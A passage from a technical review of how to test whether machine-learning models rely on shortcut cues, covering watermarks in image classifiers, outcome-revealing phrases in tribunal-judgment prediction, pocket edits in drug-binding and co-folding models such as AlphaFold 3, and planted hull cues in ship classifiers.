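The Arabic text lowered overall accuracy almost three times as much as the Japanese text but made much less difference to cartons. A tester who ranked the texts by overall drop would therefore misjudge which one the model associates with cartons. There were only 50 carton pictures, so a gain of four points is two pictures.

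The other texts are rough controls, since the same operator is applied in much the same place. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content. But the table suggests that its appearance matters a lot, and they note that the effect was stronger for texts that looked more like the training watermarks.

The same pattern appeared in CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned pictures from the web. Three versions lost 3.6 to 4.9 points overall but gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. The web pictures also included watermarked cartons. More recently, *SwordBench* tested CLIP and two other models with watermarks whose text differed by class. It keeps only combinations of class and text that cause a large drop in accuracy, which selects for strong effects but not for a particular direction of error.

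### Three questions about tribunal judgments

Removing a cue from a frozen model's input is easy to confuse with training a new model on the cue alone or without it. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) did all three in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using models that predict whether a claim succeeded in a UK employment tribunal. The input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, which language models had produced from the published judgment. Since tribunals write judgments after deciding the case, the text may give away the outcome in phrases such as "claimant failed to".

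Watson and colleagues' main model assigned weights to 5,000 three-word phrases. The language model DeepSeek marked 200 of these as revealing the outcome. Watson and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over three outcomes (win, loss and other), here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | Experiment | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the full model do? | Test it on unchanged text | 62.27 |
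| Are the phrases enough to predict outcomes? | Train a new model on the 200 phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Does the full model need them? | Mask them in the test text without retraining | 60.85 |
| Can a model learn to do without them? | Train a new model on text without them | 61.62 |

Only the masking experiment tests the frozen model. Watson and colleagues cite the 56.07 score as evidence that shortcuts can drive predictions almost entirely on their own, but that score comes from a different model, so it shows how much information the phrases carry, not how much the full model uses them. Testing whether the phrases are enough for the full model would require deleting everything else from the test text and running that model on what remains.

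Masking the phrases lowered the full model's score by only 1.42 points. This drop is hard to interpret without a matched control, since masking 200 other phrases of similar frequency might have lowered the score as much. The list of phrases is also rough. In a check of 30 phrases, DeepSeek's classification agreed with a law professor's on 53% and with a doctoral student's on 67%. One of the paper's example phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", appears to be part of the name of a common type of claim.

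The retrained model scored only 0.65 points below the original. Watson and colleagues interpret this as evidence that genuine legal signal remains once the shortcuts are gone. They may be right, but the remaining text comes from the same judgments and may reveal the outcome in ways DeepSeek didn't mark.

### How redundant cues hide reliance

Masking the phrases could have little effect even if they predict outcomes well on their own, because the rest of the text contains much of the same information. Suppose a model starts with a raw score of −3, adds 6 if it finds an outcome-revealing phrase, and adds another 6 if other wording points to the same outcome. It converts the total $s$ into a probability of "win" with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

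With both cues, the raw score is 9 and the probability is 0.9999. Masking the phrase reduces the raw score to 3, but the probability is still 0.95 and the label doesn't change. Masking only the other wording has the same result. Masking both reduces the probability to 0.05. Either cue is enough for the model to predict "win", so neither is necessary while the other is present.

In this example, the raw score falls by 6 whenever the tester removes a cue, an effect the probability doesn't show. This is a good reason to record raw scores, as *ISAAC* does. But if a model uses whichever cue is stronger instead of adding the two, removing one of two equal cues leaves the raw score unchanged too.

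Li and colleagues found a large effect of this kind with UrbanCars, a set of artificial scenes in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. A ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate on scenes in the training proportions. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background conflicted with the car, 11.2 points lower when only the second object did, and 69.2 points lower when both did, far more than the two separate drops combined. These figures compare groups of scenes, not edits to one scene, but they show that testing only one cue can greatly underestimate a model's reliance on shortcuts.

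Testers can address this by changing suspected cues separately and together. But they have to know or guess what the other cues are, so a small response to a single edit is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the edited cue.

### Calculating the uncertainty

The analysis should pair the two scores from each picture. In the horse example, the average difference of −0.26 has a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.04. If the tester treated the scores with the tag covered and those with the control patch covered as coming from separate groups of pictures, the standard error would be 0.15 and the interval would run from −0.60 to 0.08, which includes zero. Pairing gives a more precise estimate because it removes differences between pictures in how recognisable the horse is.

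Inputs that share a component need further care. *ISAAC*'s audit set has 3,044 pairs of a drug and a protein but only 208 proteins, so an unusual protein affects about 15 pairs at once. If inputs come in clusters of average size $m$, and the correlation between results in the same cluster is $\rho$, then $n$ inputs provide roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

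independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,044 pairs would be worth about 820.

A common solution is a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole clusters at random and recalculates the result each time. The bootstrap in *ISAAC* resamples inputs and the edits within them, but the paper doesn't mention resampling whole proteins, so its intervals may be too narrow. The tribunal data are also clustered, with an average of 2.5 claims per judgment. Watson and colleagues never split a judgment's claims between the training and test sets, but they report no interval for the effect of masking.

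To support a claim about one finished model, a tester can resample the inputs without doing more training runs. A claim that one type of model relies on a cue more than another also requires several training runs, to account for differences between seeds. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with large differences between seeds, 95% intervals that left out this variation contained the true difference between two training methods only about 53% of the time. Adding more runs didn't help, because the intervals still left out the variation between runs.

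Showing that two training methods are equally accurate can take many runs. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison with two runs per method, in which the average AUROCs differed by less than 0.006. They estimate that such a comparison had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence within 0.01, and that raising the chance to 80% would require about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. The 12-run estimate is based on the spread among four runs, and its 95% interval is 4 to 3,542.

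Auditing only the inputs that a model originally got right makes any edit look harmful, because a right answer can only stay right or become wrong. Singh's comparison of compressed models, which changes the model instead of the input, shows how large the distortion can be. Of all the problems, 9.12% went from right in the first version to wrong in the second, and 8.54% went from wrong to right. An audit of only the problems that the first version got right would show 12.3% becoming wrong and miss all the improvements.

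A matched control on the same inputs goes through the same selection, so subtracting its effect removes some of this distortion, but it can't restore the excluded inputs. A model that follows the background gets every waterbird on land wrong, so an audit limited to its right answers would contain none of these conflict cases. Selecting right answers separately for each model also gives each a different audit set, even if their accuracies are equal. It is better to test all models on all inputs and report results for right and wrong answers separately.

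## What have interventions shown about models of drug binding?

Many drugs work by fitting into a hollow in a protein, called the binding pocket, and blocking the protein's function. Models of drug-target interaction predict whether a drug binds to a protein. They suit interventional tests because, for many proteins, biologists already know which part should affect the prediction.

*ISAAC* (May 2026) tests three models of drug binding, and *I-SAFE* (Tarantino, Auricchio and Giudici, 2026) tests the same three with a different measure. Each model takes two strings of text as input. One describes the drug's atoms and bonds, and the other lists the protein's amino acids, called residues, in order. The model outputs a score, and a higher score means binding is more likely. The data come from Davis, a collection of measurements on drugs that block kinases, which are enzymes that attach phosphate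 groups to other molecules.

### Why shortcuts are likely

Some proteins bind many of the drugs in a dataset and others bind almost none, so a model can do well by learning how often each protein binds and ignoring the drug. Suppose one protein binds 8 of 10 drugs and another binds 2 of 10. Always predicting "binds" for the first and "doesn't bind" for the second is right on 16 of the 20 pairs and gives an AUROC of 0.80. A random split doesn't expose this shortcut, because most of the proteins in the test set also appear in the training set.

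In *TAPB*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this problem target prior bias. They looked for it in two earlier models by replacing the internal features of either the drug or the protein with random numbers. The models' internal representations of pairs that bind still clustered together when they replaced the drug's features, but the clustering was much weaker or absent when they replaced the protein's. They then retrained one of the models on data in which the drugs had lopsided records and the proteins did not, and the pattern reversed. When both had balanced records, the clustering disappeared. These experiments used two other datasets, but Lin and colleagues also report target prior bias in Davis.

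The intended cue is the fit between the drug and the pocket. KLIFS, a database of kinase structures, lists the residues that form each kinase's pocket, typically about 85. *ISAAC* uses these lists as its structural prior. Of the 379 proteins in the Davis test data, 321 have a KLIFS entry, and for 208 of those *ISAAC* matched every pocket residue to a position in the sequence. Each of the 3,044 audited pairs consists of one of these 208 proteins and a drug.

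### The Reasoning Score

For each pair, *ISAAC* changes random subsets of the pocket residues and, as a matched control, the same number of random residues outside the pocket. It changes them either by masking, which replaces a residue with the letter X, or by substitution, which replaces it with another amino acid of the same chemical class.

Write $m_{\text{pocket}}(x)$ for the median change in pair $x$'s score after pocket edits, with its sign, and $m_{\text{control}}(x)$ for the median change after control edits. The Reasoning Score is

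$$RS(x) = \frac{|m_{\text{pocket}}(x)|}{|m_{\text{pocket}}(x)| + |m_{\text{control}}(x)|}$$

It is set to 0.5 if both medians are zero. A score above 0.5 means that pocket edits had the larger median effect. The model's overall score is the average over all pairs. Here are three invented pairs, with five edits of each kind:

| Pair | Changes after pocket edits | Changes after control edits | Medians | $RS$ |
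|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6, −0.5, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, +0.1 | −0.5 and −0.1 | 0.83 |
| B | −0.9, −0.7, +0.05, +0.6, +0.8 | −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, +0.1 | +0.05 and −0.1 | 0.33 |
| C | −0.004, −0.003, −0.002, −0.001, 0 | −0.002, −0.001, −0.001, 0, +0.001 | −0.002 and −0.001 | 0.67 |

In pair B, pocket edits moved the score by an average of 0.61 regardless of direction, six times as much as control edits did. But the increases and decreases cancel in the median, which *ISAAC* treats as a sign of weak alignment with the pocket. That may be too harsh, because some substitutions in a real pocket could strengthen binding while others weaken it.

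Pair C has a fairly high score although the model barely responds to the protein. The score is a ratio, so it does not measure the size of the responses. A model that did not respond to the protein at all would score exactly 0.5.

*ISAAC* also pools the changes from all pairs and calculates two further measures. The separation coefficient is the gap between the median pocket change and the median control change, divided by the interquartile range of the pocket changes (the width of their middle half). The overlap is the share of control changes that fall within that middle half. These are the averages over five training runs of each model:

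| Model | AUROC (95% interval) | Reasoning Score | Separation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 (0.874 to 0.879) | 0.414 | 0.061 | 0.347 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 (0.900 to 0.917) | 0.441 | 0.079 | 0.379 |
| TAPB | 0.882 (0.833 to 0.909) | 0.521 | 0.458 | 0.417 |

DeepDTA (2018) and DeepConvDTI (2019) are convolutional networks. TAPB, which Lin and colleagues built to counter target prior bias, uses attention to weight each residue differently for each drug. *ISAAC* concludes that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in how they respond to the pocket, and that TAPB probably scores higher because of its attention.

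### How firm is TAPB's lead?

TAPB's score depends heavily on the operator:

| Model | Masking | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.440 | 0.586 |

Under masking, TAPB scores below 0.5, like the other two models, and its 95% interval overlaps with DeepDTA's. Only the substitution results show TAPB responding more to the pocket than to the rest of the protein. *ISAAC* defends the finding by noting that the three models rank in the same order under both operators. That supports only the weaker claim that TAPB scores higher than the others, and under masking its lead over DeepDTA is only 0.013.

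The results also vary between training runs. TAPB's narrow interval for the Reasoning Score, 0.512 to 0.530, leaves out this variation because *ISAAC* calculated an interval within each run and averaged them. On a related measure, the variation is large. Pocket edits had the larger median effect in 53.5% of TAPB's pairs, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points across the five runs. The resulting 95% interval, about 39% to 68%, includes 50%, so it doesn't establish that TAPB responds more to pocket edits than to control edits. The corresponding intervals for the two older models are below 50%, at 27% to 39% for DeepConvDTI and 36% to 43% for DeepDTA, which is stronger evidence that they respond more to control edits.

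*ISAAC* also divides the size of the pocket median by the size of the control median and averages the ratios, which gives 1.245 for TAPB. This measure can mislead in TAPB's favour, because an average of ratios can exceed 1 even when neither effect tends to be larger. For example, if the pocket effect is twice the control effect in one pair and half of it in another, the average ratio is 1.25.

It is also uncertain how similar the models' accuracies are. TAPB's AUROC interval runs from 0.833 to 0.909, so TAPB could be several points worse than DeepDTA or about as good. The intervals for the other two are very narrow, but Tarantino and colleagues report that only 154 of the 3,044 pairs bind. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.88 based on 154 positive examples has a standard error of about 0.018, which would make the interval roughly 0.07 wide. DeepConvDTI's interval is only 0.005 wide,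 so it evidently describes variation between training runs and excludes the uncertainty due to the small number of binding pairs.

### Scattered controls and convolutional networks

*ISAAC*'s control edits match the pocket edits in operator and number of residues, but not in how those residues are spaced along the sequence. Pocket residues tend to be next to each other. Of the residues changed in a pocket edit, 92.2% had a changed neighbour, compared with 19.5% in a control edit. The first and last changed residues were 227 positions apart on average in pocket edits and 754 in control edits.

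The spacing of edited residues matters for convolutional networks, which slide a short window along the sequence and apply the same calculation at every position. If the window covers eight residues, an isolated residue lies in eight windows, but five adjacent residues together lie in only 12 because their windows overlap. Editing 20 residues therefore affects 48 windows if the residues form four separate blocks of five, but 160 if they are all far apart.

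Suppose each affected window lowers the model's score by 0.01, wherever it is in the protein. The pocket edit lowers the score by 0.48 and the control edit by 1.60, so the Reasoning Score is 0.48/2.08, or 0.23. This model weights all regions equally and uses no shortcut, yet its Reasoning Score is far below 0.5. Even if windows in the pocket counted three times as much as the others, the Reasoning Score would be only 0.47.

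The overlap figures suggest that something like this happened. If pocket edits and control edits produced the same distribution of changes, the overlap would be 0.5. For the two convolutional networks, the medians nearly coincide but the overlaps are only 0.347 and 0.379, so the control changes must be more spread out. If both kinds of change were normally distributed, the control changes would be about 1.5 times as spread out for DeepConvDTI and 1.4 times for DeepDTA. For TAPB, two normal distributions of equal width with the reported separation would have an overlap of 0.42, almost exactly the reported value. Scattered edits thus seem to have unusually large effects in the convolutional networks but not in TAPB. Either the windows or real reliance on residues outside the pocket could explain this.

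*ISAAC* acknowledges the mismatch but argues that it can't be the whole explanation, because the mismatch did not push all three models in the same direction. But the window argument applies to networks that depend mainly on convolution, so a difference between models is what we would expect if it were right. *ISAAC*'s point does rule out that scattered edits have larger effects in every kind of model.

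A better control would edit residues outside the pocket that have the same arrangement as the pocket residues. For example, if a pocket edit changes residues 40 to 44 and 90 to 96, the control could change residues 240 to 244 and 290 to 296, provided these lie outside the pocket. *ISAAC* describes this kind of geometry-matched control as a natural next step.

### TAPB's training resembles the control edits

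To stop TAPB from memorising proteins, Lin and colleagues trained it to predict whether a drug would bind from incomplete and corrupted protein features. In each training step, they deleted a random 70% of the protein's residue features, then gave each remaining one a 20% chance of being replaced by a random feature. This left about 24% of the features intact.

*ISAAC*'s control edits are also random and scattered, so TAPB may respond weakly to them because it was trained on similar damage. That would raise its Reasoning Score even if it used the pocket no better than the other models. Training also damaged pocket residues, but usually in scattered places, and seldom a whole block of neighbours with nothing else. The resemblance isn't exact, because training damaged the features that ESM-2, a separate pretrained network, computes from the sequence as input to TAPB, whereas the audit changes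 the sequence itself. ESM-2 can therefore spread the effect of one changed residue to its neighbours.

TAPB differs from the convolutional networks in its attention, its pretrained features and its training, and a comparison of three models can't separate these explanations. Lin and colleagues have already built versions of TAPB that would help separate them. One has the pretrained features but no random deletion, and another adds the deletion and replacement. Auditing both would show whether training on inputs with scattered deletions and replacements raises the Reasoning Score. Lin and colleagues also added random deletion to the two earlier models, which could be audited in the same way.

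Lin and colleagues provide a little direct evidence about TAPB's attention. In two complexes with known structures, they found that it highlighted some of the residues that touch the drug. They report that only a few of the model's eight attention heads (separate sets of weights) did so, and that the heads agreed poorly with one another.

### I-SAFE and the order of the scores

The Reasoning Score summarises each pair separately. Tarantino and colleagues instead compare the whole list of scores before and after an edit, to see whether the edit keeps the pairs in the same order. Their main measure is the Wasserstein Coherence Metric (WCM). Let $u_i$ be the score of pair $i$ before the edit and $v_i$ its score afterwards. Let $u_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ be the same scores with each list sorted from lowest to highest. Then

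$$\text{WCM} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (u_{(i)} - v_{(i)})^2}{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}}$$

The denominator adds up how far each pair's score actually moved. The numerator adds up how far the scores would have moved if the edit had produced the same list of numbers without changing the order. Suppose four pairs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 before an edit:

| Scores after the edit | Sum of squares, actual pairs | Sum of squares, sorted lists | WCM |
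|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, every score falls by 1 and the order stays the same, so WCM is 0. In the last row, the scores are the same numbers as before but belong to different pairs, so WCM is 1. A lower WCM means the order is better preserved, which Tarantino and colleagues call a more coherent response.

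For each model, the contrast is the WCM for control edits minus the WCM for pocket edits. A positive contrast means that pocket edits preserved the order better than control edits did.

| Model | WCM, pocket edits | WCM, control edits | Contrast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPB | 0.443 | 0.507 | +0.063 (0.028 to 0.099) |
| DeepConvDTI | 0.512 | 0.466 | −0.046 (−0.081 to −0.012) |
| DeepDTA | 0.768 | 0.755 | −0.013 (−0.057 to 0.031) |

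A second measure, which compares only the quartiles of the two lists, also has a clearly positive contrast for TAPB (+0.093) and contrasts near zero for the other two models. A third measure is a version of WCM that first removes any average shift in the scores. Its contrast is negative for all three models, including TAPB (−0.038, interval −0.082 to 0.006).

TAPB's advantage thus depends on pocket edits moving many of its scores in the same direction. The reported values imply that its average shift was roughly 0.51 times the typical (root-mean-square) change under pocket edits and 0.42 times under control edits. For the other two models, the ratio was below 0.15 for both kinds of edit. The Reasoning Score uses signed medians, so it also rewards consistent shifts within each pair. *I-SAFE* describes the pattern in more detail, but it uses the same proteins, models and type of control as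 *ISAAC*, so it doesn't independently confirm those results. The scattered controls could affect the results of both papers.

It is also unclear whether a good model should preserve the order. If an edit destroys the pocket, the score of a drug that binds should fall sharply, while the scores of drugs that never bound should hardly change. For example, if three non-binding pairs score 1, 2 and 3 and a binding pair scores 10, a model that responds correctly might lower the 10 to 1 and leave the others alone, which gives a WCM of 0.21. A model that subtracts 1 from every score gets a perfect 0. Only 5% of the audited pairs bind, so the WCM mostly reflects changes in the scores of non-binding pairs.

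Both audits keep the drug fixed, which leaves target prior bias largely untested. A model could identify a kinase from its pocket residues and base its prediction on how often that kinase binds drugs. Pocket edits would then change its output strongly, and it would get a high Reasoning Score despite using a shortcut. To detect this, a tester could make the same pocket edits with different drugs and check whether their effect depends on the drug. *ISAAC* and Tarantino and colleagues both list edits to the drug as future work.

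### Destroying the pocket

Both audits compare the sizes or patterns of a model's responses. A simpler test is to destroy the part of the input that should matter and see whether the prediction changes at all. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with co-folding models, which predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a small molecule, or ligand, bound to it. The researchers tested AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, and three similar models: RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

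Their first example was CDK2, a kinase, with ATP, the molecule from which kinases take phosphate groups. They changed all 11 residues whose side chains lie close to ATP, in three ways:

- Removal replaces each residue with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This takes away the side chains that hold ATP in place.
- Packing replaces each residue with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water. The pocket should then be too full for ATP.
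- Inversion replaces each residue with one of very different size and polarity, such as a small polar residue with a large non-polar one.

After removal, all four models still placed ATP in much the same position. After packing, some predictions moved ATP partly out of the pocket, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. After inversion, the models again kept ATP in the original site.

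All four models' training sets included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test with an inhibitor bound to another kinase, MEK1. This complex was not in any of the training sets. Three models placed the inhibitor correctly in the unmodified protein and in nearly the same position after each edit. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced it even in the unmodified protein, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of the edits.

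They then applied the three edits to 285 complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand's atoms were within a root-mean-square distance of 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) from their measured positions. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% were correct for the unmodified proteins. After the edits, 42% to 52% still had the ligand in its original position.

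The edits lowered the share by 26 to 36 percentage points, so AlphaFold 3 does respond to the pocket, but often it does not. Masters and colleagues report that, after each type of edit, AlphaFold 3 kept the ligand in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly.

The study did not include matched edits elsewhere in the proteins, so the drop of 26 to 36 points could partly reflect general disruption. The many unchanged predictions are informative even without this control.

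### Should the prediction have changed?

An unchanged prediction is evidence against a model only if the correct answer changed. Masters and colleagues have no laboratory measurements showing that their altered proteins no longer bind the ligands. For a few cases, they used funnel metadynamics, a physics-based simulation that estimates how much of the time a ligand stays bound.

| System | Estimated share of time bound |
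|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unmodified | 61% |
| CDK2 after removal | 42% |
| CDK2 after packing | 0% |
| CDK2 after inversion | 0% |
| Glucose dehydrogenase with glucose | 91% |
| The same, one methyl group added to glucose | 81% |
| The same, two methyl groups added | 6% |
| The same, three or more methyl groups added | 0% |

The removal test is weak evidence of a fault in the model, because ATP may still bind to a pocket lined with glycine. Masters and colleagues explain that ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and has plenty of room. Packing and inversion are much better tests, since ATP did not bind in the simulations after either change.

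The glucose experiment shows that expectations about binding can mislead. Adding methyl groups to glucose removes its ability to form certain bonds, but in a simulation by Masters and colleagues, glucose with one methyl group was still bound to its pocket 81% of the time. Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket at that step, which they describe as the expected response. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually and may have been more accurate there. By the third methyl group, Chai-1's prediction agreed with the simulation, while Boltz-1 kept even the fully altered glucose near its original site.

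They also replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups with positively charged ones. The pocket is also positively charged, so it should repel these groups, and the simulations found no binding. All four models still placed the altered molecule in the pocket at first, and only AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved part of it out as the charge increased.

The journal's published *Peer Review File* includes a check that isn't in the main results. In reply to a reviewer, the researchers took the ligands out of the predicted structures and ran Smina, a conventional docking program that searches for the position with the best estimated binding energy. Smina's position was 2.7 ångströms from the reference for unmodified CDK2, 2.6 after removal, 2.3 after packing and 9.4 after inversion. So even a program with explicit formulas for physical forces still placed the ligand near the reference after packing.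 This may be because the predicted structure already had a space where the co-folding model had put the ligand. Still, a missing response doesn't by itself show that a method contains no physics.

### Could the models have said no?

Co-folding models learn from structures in which the ligand is bound, and they always output a position for it. One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* objected that it is unsurprising if such a model can't recognise a pair that doesn't bind. On this view, the model predicts where the ligand would sit if it did bind, so the original pocket may be a sensible guess even after the edits. Masters and colleagues point out that the models could have put the ligand anywhere on the protein's surface. Overlapping atoms are also wrong whether or not the prediction assumes binding.

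A model's confidence score could instead indicate that a prediction is unreliable. Another reviewer noted that, in the individual examples, confidence was above 90 for the unmodified complexes and below 90 after the edits, and argued that only predictions above 90 should count. The researchers replied that fewer than 5% of the 285 unmodified complexes reached an average ligand confidence of 90, although about 80% of the 285 were predicted correctly. A threshold of 90 would therefore discard nearly all the correct predictions. With a threshold of 80, they still found the ligand in its original position in 42% to 52% of cases.

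Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, offer a reason why confidence might not fall much. They describe the score as confidence in the predicted position, assuming the interaction is real. They also review evidence that many designed proteins with high scores of this kind do not bind in experiments. A user who reads the score as the probability of binding would be misusing it, but the models provide no obvious alternative score for a pair that may not bind.

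### Did the edit reach the information the model uses?

Besides the protein's sequence, most co-folding models receive an alignment of similar sequences from other proteins and sometimes templates, which are known structures of related proteins. If a tester changes 11 residues in a protein of several hundred, the search for related proteins will probably return the same results as before. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment and templates may be identical before and after the edits. A prediction could then stay the same because these inputs still describe the original pocket.

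Here too, redundant cues hide what the model relies on. *AlphaInterp* (2026) supports this by analysing AlphaFold 3's internal activations and testing the model on a series of degraded inputs. It finds that the model depends mainly on the alignment and much less on the raw sequence. Accuracy held up when the alignment was heavily damaged but collapsed without one, and a few distantly related sequences restored most of the accuracy. *AlphaInterp* concludes that AlphaFold 3 uses the alignment to recognise a known type of fold. Its tests concern protein structure, so they don't directly show what determines the ligand's position.

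The researchers gave reviewers two reasons to think that alignments aren't the whole explanation. First, alignments contain no information about how proteins evolved together with small drug-like molecules, so they shouldn't determine where a ligand goes. Second, Chai-1 had the same problem, although according to their reply it doesn't use alignments in this way. The first reason is the weaker one, because an alignment can identify the protein as a kinase, and a model that has seen many kinases may have learned where their ligands usually sit. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) also reports unchanged structures from ESMFold, which uses ESM-2 features in place of an alignment.

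If the alignment is responsible, the model still has a practical fault, because people who want to know a mutation's effect usually change the sequence and let the software find the alignment. But the fix depends on the cause. A tester could separate the effects of the two inputs by editing the sequence alone, then the same positions throughout the alignment, then both.

The alignment also complicates one of the study's controls. A reviewer asked whether the edits might have made the proteins unfold, in which case the ligand's position would mean little. The researchers ran AlphaFold 3 on the altered proteins without ligands, and it predicted nearly the same overall structure for 95% of them. However, *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* reports that AlphaFold 3 still predicts the same structures after mutations to as many as 40% of a protein's residues, including mutations chosen to destabilise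 it. AlphaFold 3 would therefore probably predict the same structure whether or not the real protein unfolded, so the control doesn't show that the altered proteins would stay folded.

### Later models and new structures

Some conflict cases occur naturally. Most ligands of a given protein family bind in the same main pocket, but allosteric ligands bind elsewhere. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors, a large family of proteins that many drugs target. They chose receptors from families that were absent from the reported training set. The model often placed allosteric ligands in the main pocket, as one would expect if it relied on where ligands usually bind. Its interface confidence score was below 0.80 in all of these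 cases, so low confidence was a useful warning here, unlike in the pocket edits.

Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1x, was more accurate overall, but mostly on the 73 complexes that its larger training set included. On the other 180, it was not significantly better (p = 0.13). Most of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells physics-based software for the same purpose, and they recommend combining the two approaches.

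A test on a different task also suggests that Boltz-2 relies on similarity to its training data. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* (2026) measured how well Boltz-2 separates molecules that bind from molecules that don't. The model did very well on some proteins and worse than ordinary docking on another. Its success was strongly correlated with how similar the binding molecules were to ligands in ChEMBL, a database that supplied much of its training data. The result is observational, so the proteins with familiar ligands may also have been easier for other reasons.

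*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in the models' favour. It compared predictions with 489 unpublished crystal structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each predicted about 70% of the ligand positions to within 2 ångströms, Boltz-2 predicted 53%, and the docking program DOCK3.7 predicted 40%. AlphaFold 3's errors did not correlate meaningfully with how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data.

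All three co-folding models put about 90% of the ligands in the right area, which a model might achieve by putting every ligand in the usual pocket, but getting the orientation right for 70% of them requires information about the ligand. This result is still compatible with those of the pocket edits. Mac1 was familiar, because up to 326 earlier structures of it with ligands were public before the models' training cut-off dates, and its sequence was unaltered. A model that has learned how chemical groups tend to sit in a known pocket could predict new ligands well and still fail to change its predictions when the pocket is destroyed.

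Kim and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 rarely predicted changes in the protein's own shape. It predicted the change in four of the 19 structures where the protein's backbone was twisted near the ligand, and in none of another 20 where a loop had swung open. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) similarly finds that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predict the deformations caused by real mutations with limited accuracy, particularly where a single mutation has a strong effect.

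## Do the tests give the right answer when the shortcut is planted?

Nobody knows how much the drug-binding models rely on the pocket, so nobody can check whether an audit has ranked them correctly. The same problem affects almost any model trained on natural data. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut. They add a cue to the training data that matches the label most of the time, then train several models by methods that should make them rely on it to different degrees. A sound test should rank these models correctly by how much they rely on the cue.

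Even when the shortcut is planted, we need an independent way to tell which models use it. Adebayo and colleagues, who were testing attribution maps, could do this with an intervention. They added a hospital tag to X-rays and checked whether the prediction changed. Validating an intervention requires a different standard, usually worst-group accuracy.

### A planted hull

*HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) uses pictures of ships. A ship's type shows mainly in its superstructure, the part above the hull, such as the deck cranes of a bulk carrier, while hulls look more alike. The method divides each ship into six cells by cutting the hull and the superstructure into three along the ship's length. It then replaces chosen cells with the corresponding cells of another ship, fitted to the original outline, and records whether a frozen classifier's answer changes.

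For the validation, they used two labels that depended on the superstructure and planted a hull cue that matched the label in 90% of the training pictures. In the test pictures, the cue was unrelated to the label. One version of the cue was a red or blue tint on the hull. In another, they pasted one of two particular hulls onto each ship. They then fine-tuned copies of ResNet-50 in five ways, with three seeds each:

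- Ordinary training does nothing to prevent shortcut reliance.
- JTT trains one model, then trains another with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong.
- SUBG discards examples until all four combinations of label and hull cue are equally common.
- GroupDRO minimises the error on the worst group.
- DFR keeps an ordinarily trained network but retrains its last layer on data with equal groups.

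The flip rates here are for switching the hull cue and count only pictures the model originally got right. The figures for pasted hulls are averages over three pairs of hulls.

| Training method | Uses group labels? | Tinted hull: worst-group accuracy | Tinted hull: flip rate | Pasted hull: worst-group accuracy | Pasted hull: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 37.3% | 38.9% | 19.7% | 56.3% |
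| JTT | No | 41.0% | 34.3% | 25.0% | 52.9% |
| SUBG | Yes | 42.0% | 33.5% | 24.4% | 50.4% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 60.0% | 19.6% | 47.1% | 26.9% |
| DFR | Yes | 73.0% | 12.0% | 65.3% | 12.3% |

Models with lower worst-group accuracy generally had higher flip rates. For recolouring, which also included tinted backgrounds and a small watermark, the correlation was −0.97 over 35 combinations of cue, training method and seed. For pasted hulls, it was −0.941 over 45 combinations. These 45 are not independent because they share hulls, methods and seeds, but resampling whole training runs still gave a narrow interval, from −0.964 to −0.916.

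Attribution maps were much less informative about the same tinted-hull models. GradCAM placed 34% of total importance on the hull after ordinary training and 31% after DFR, although the flip rate fell by more than two-thirds.

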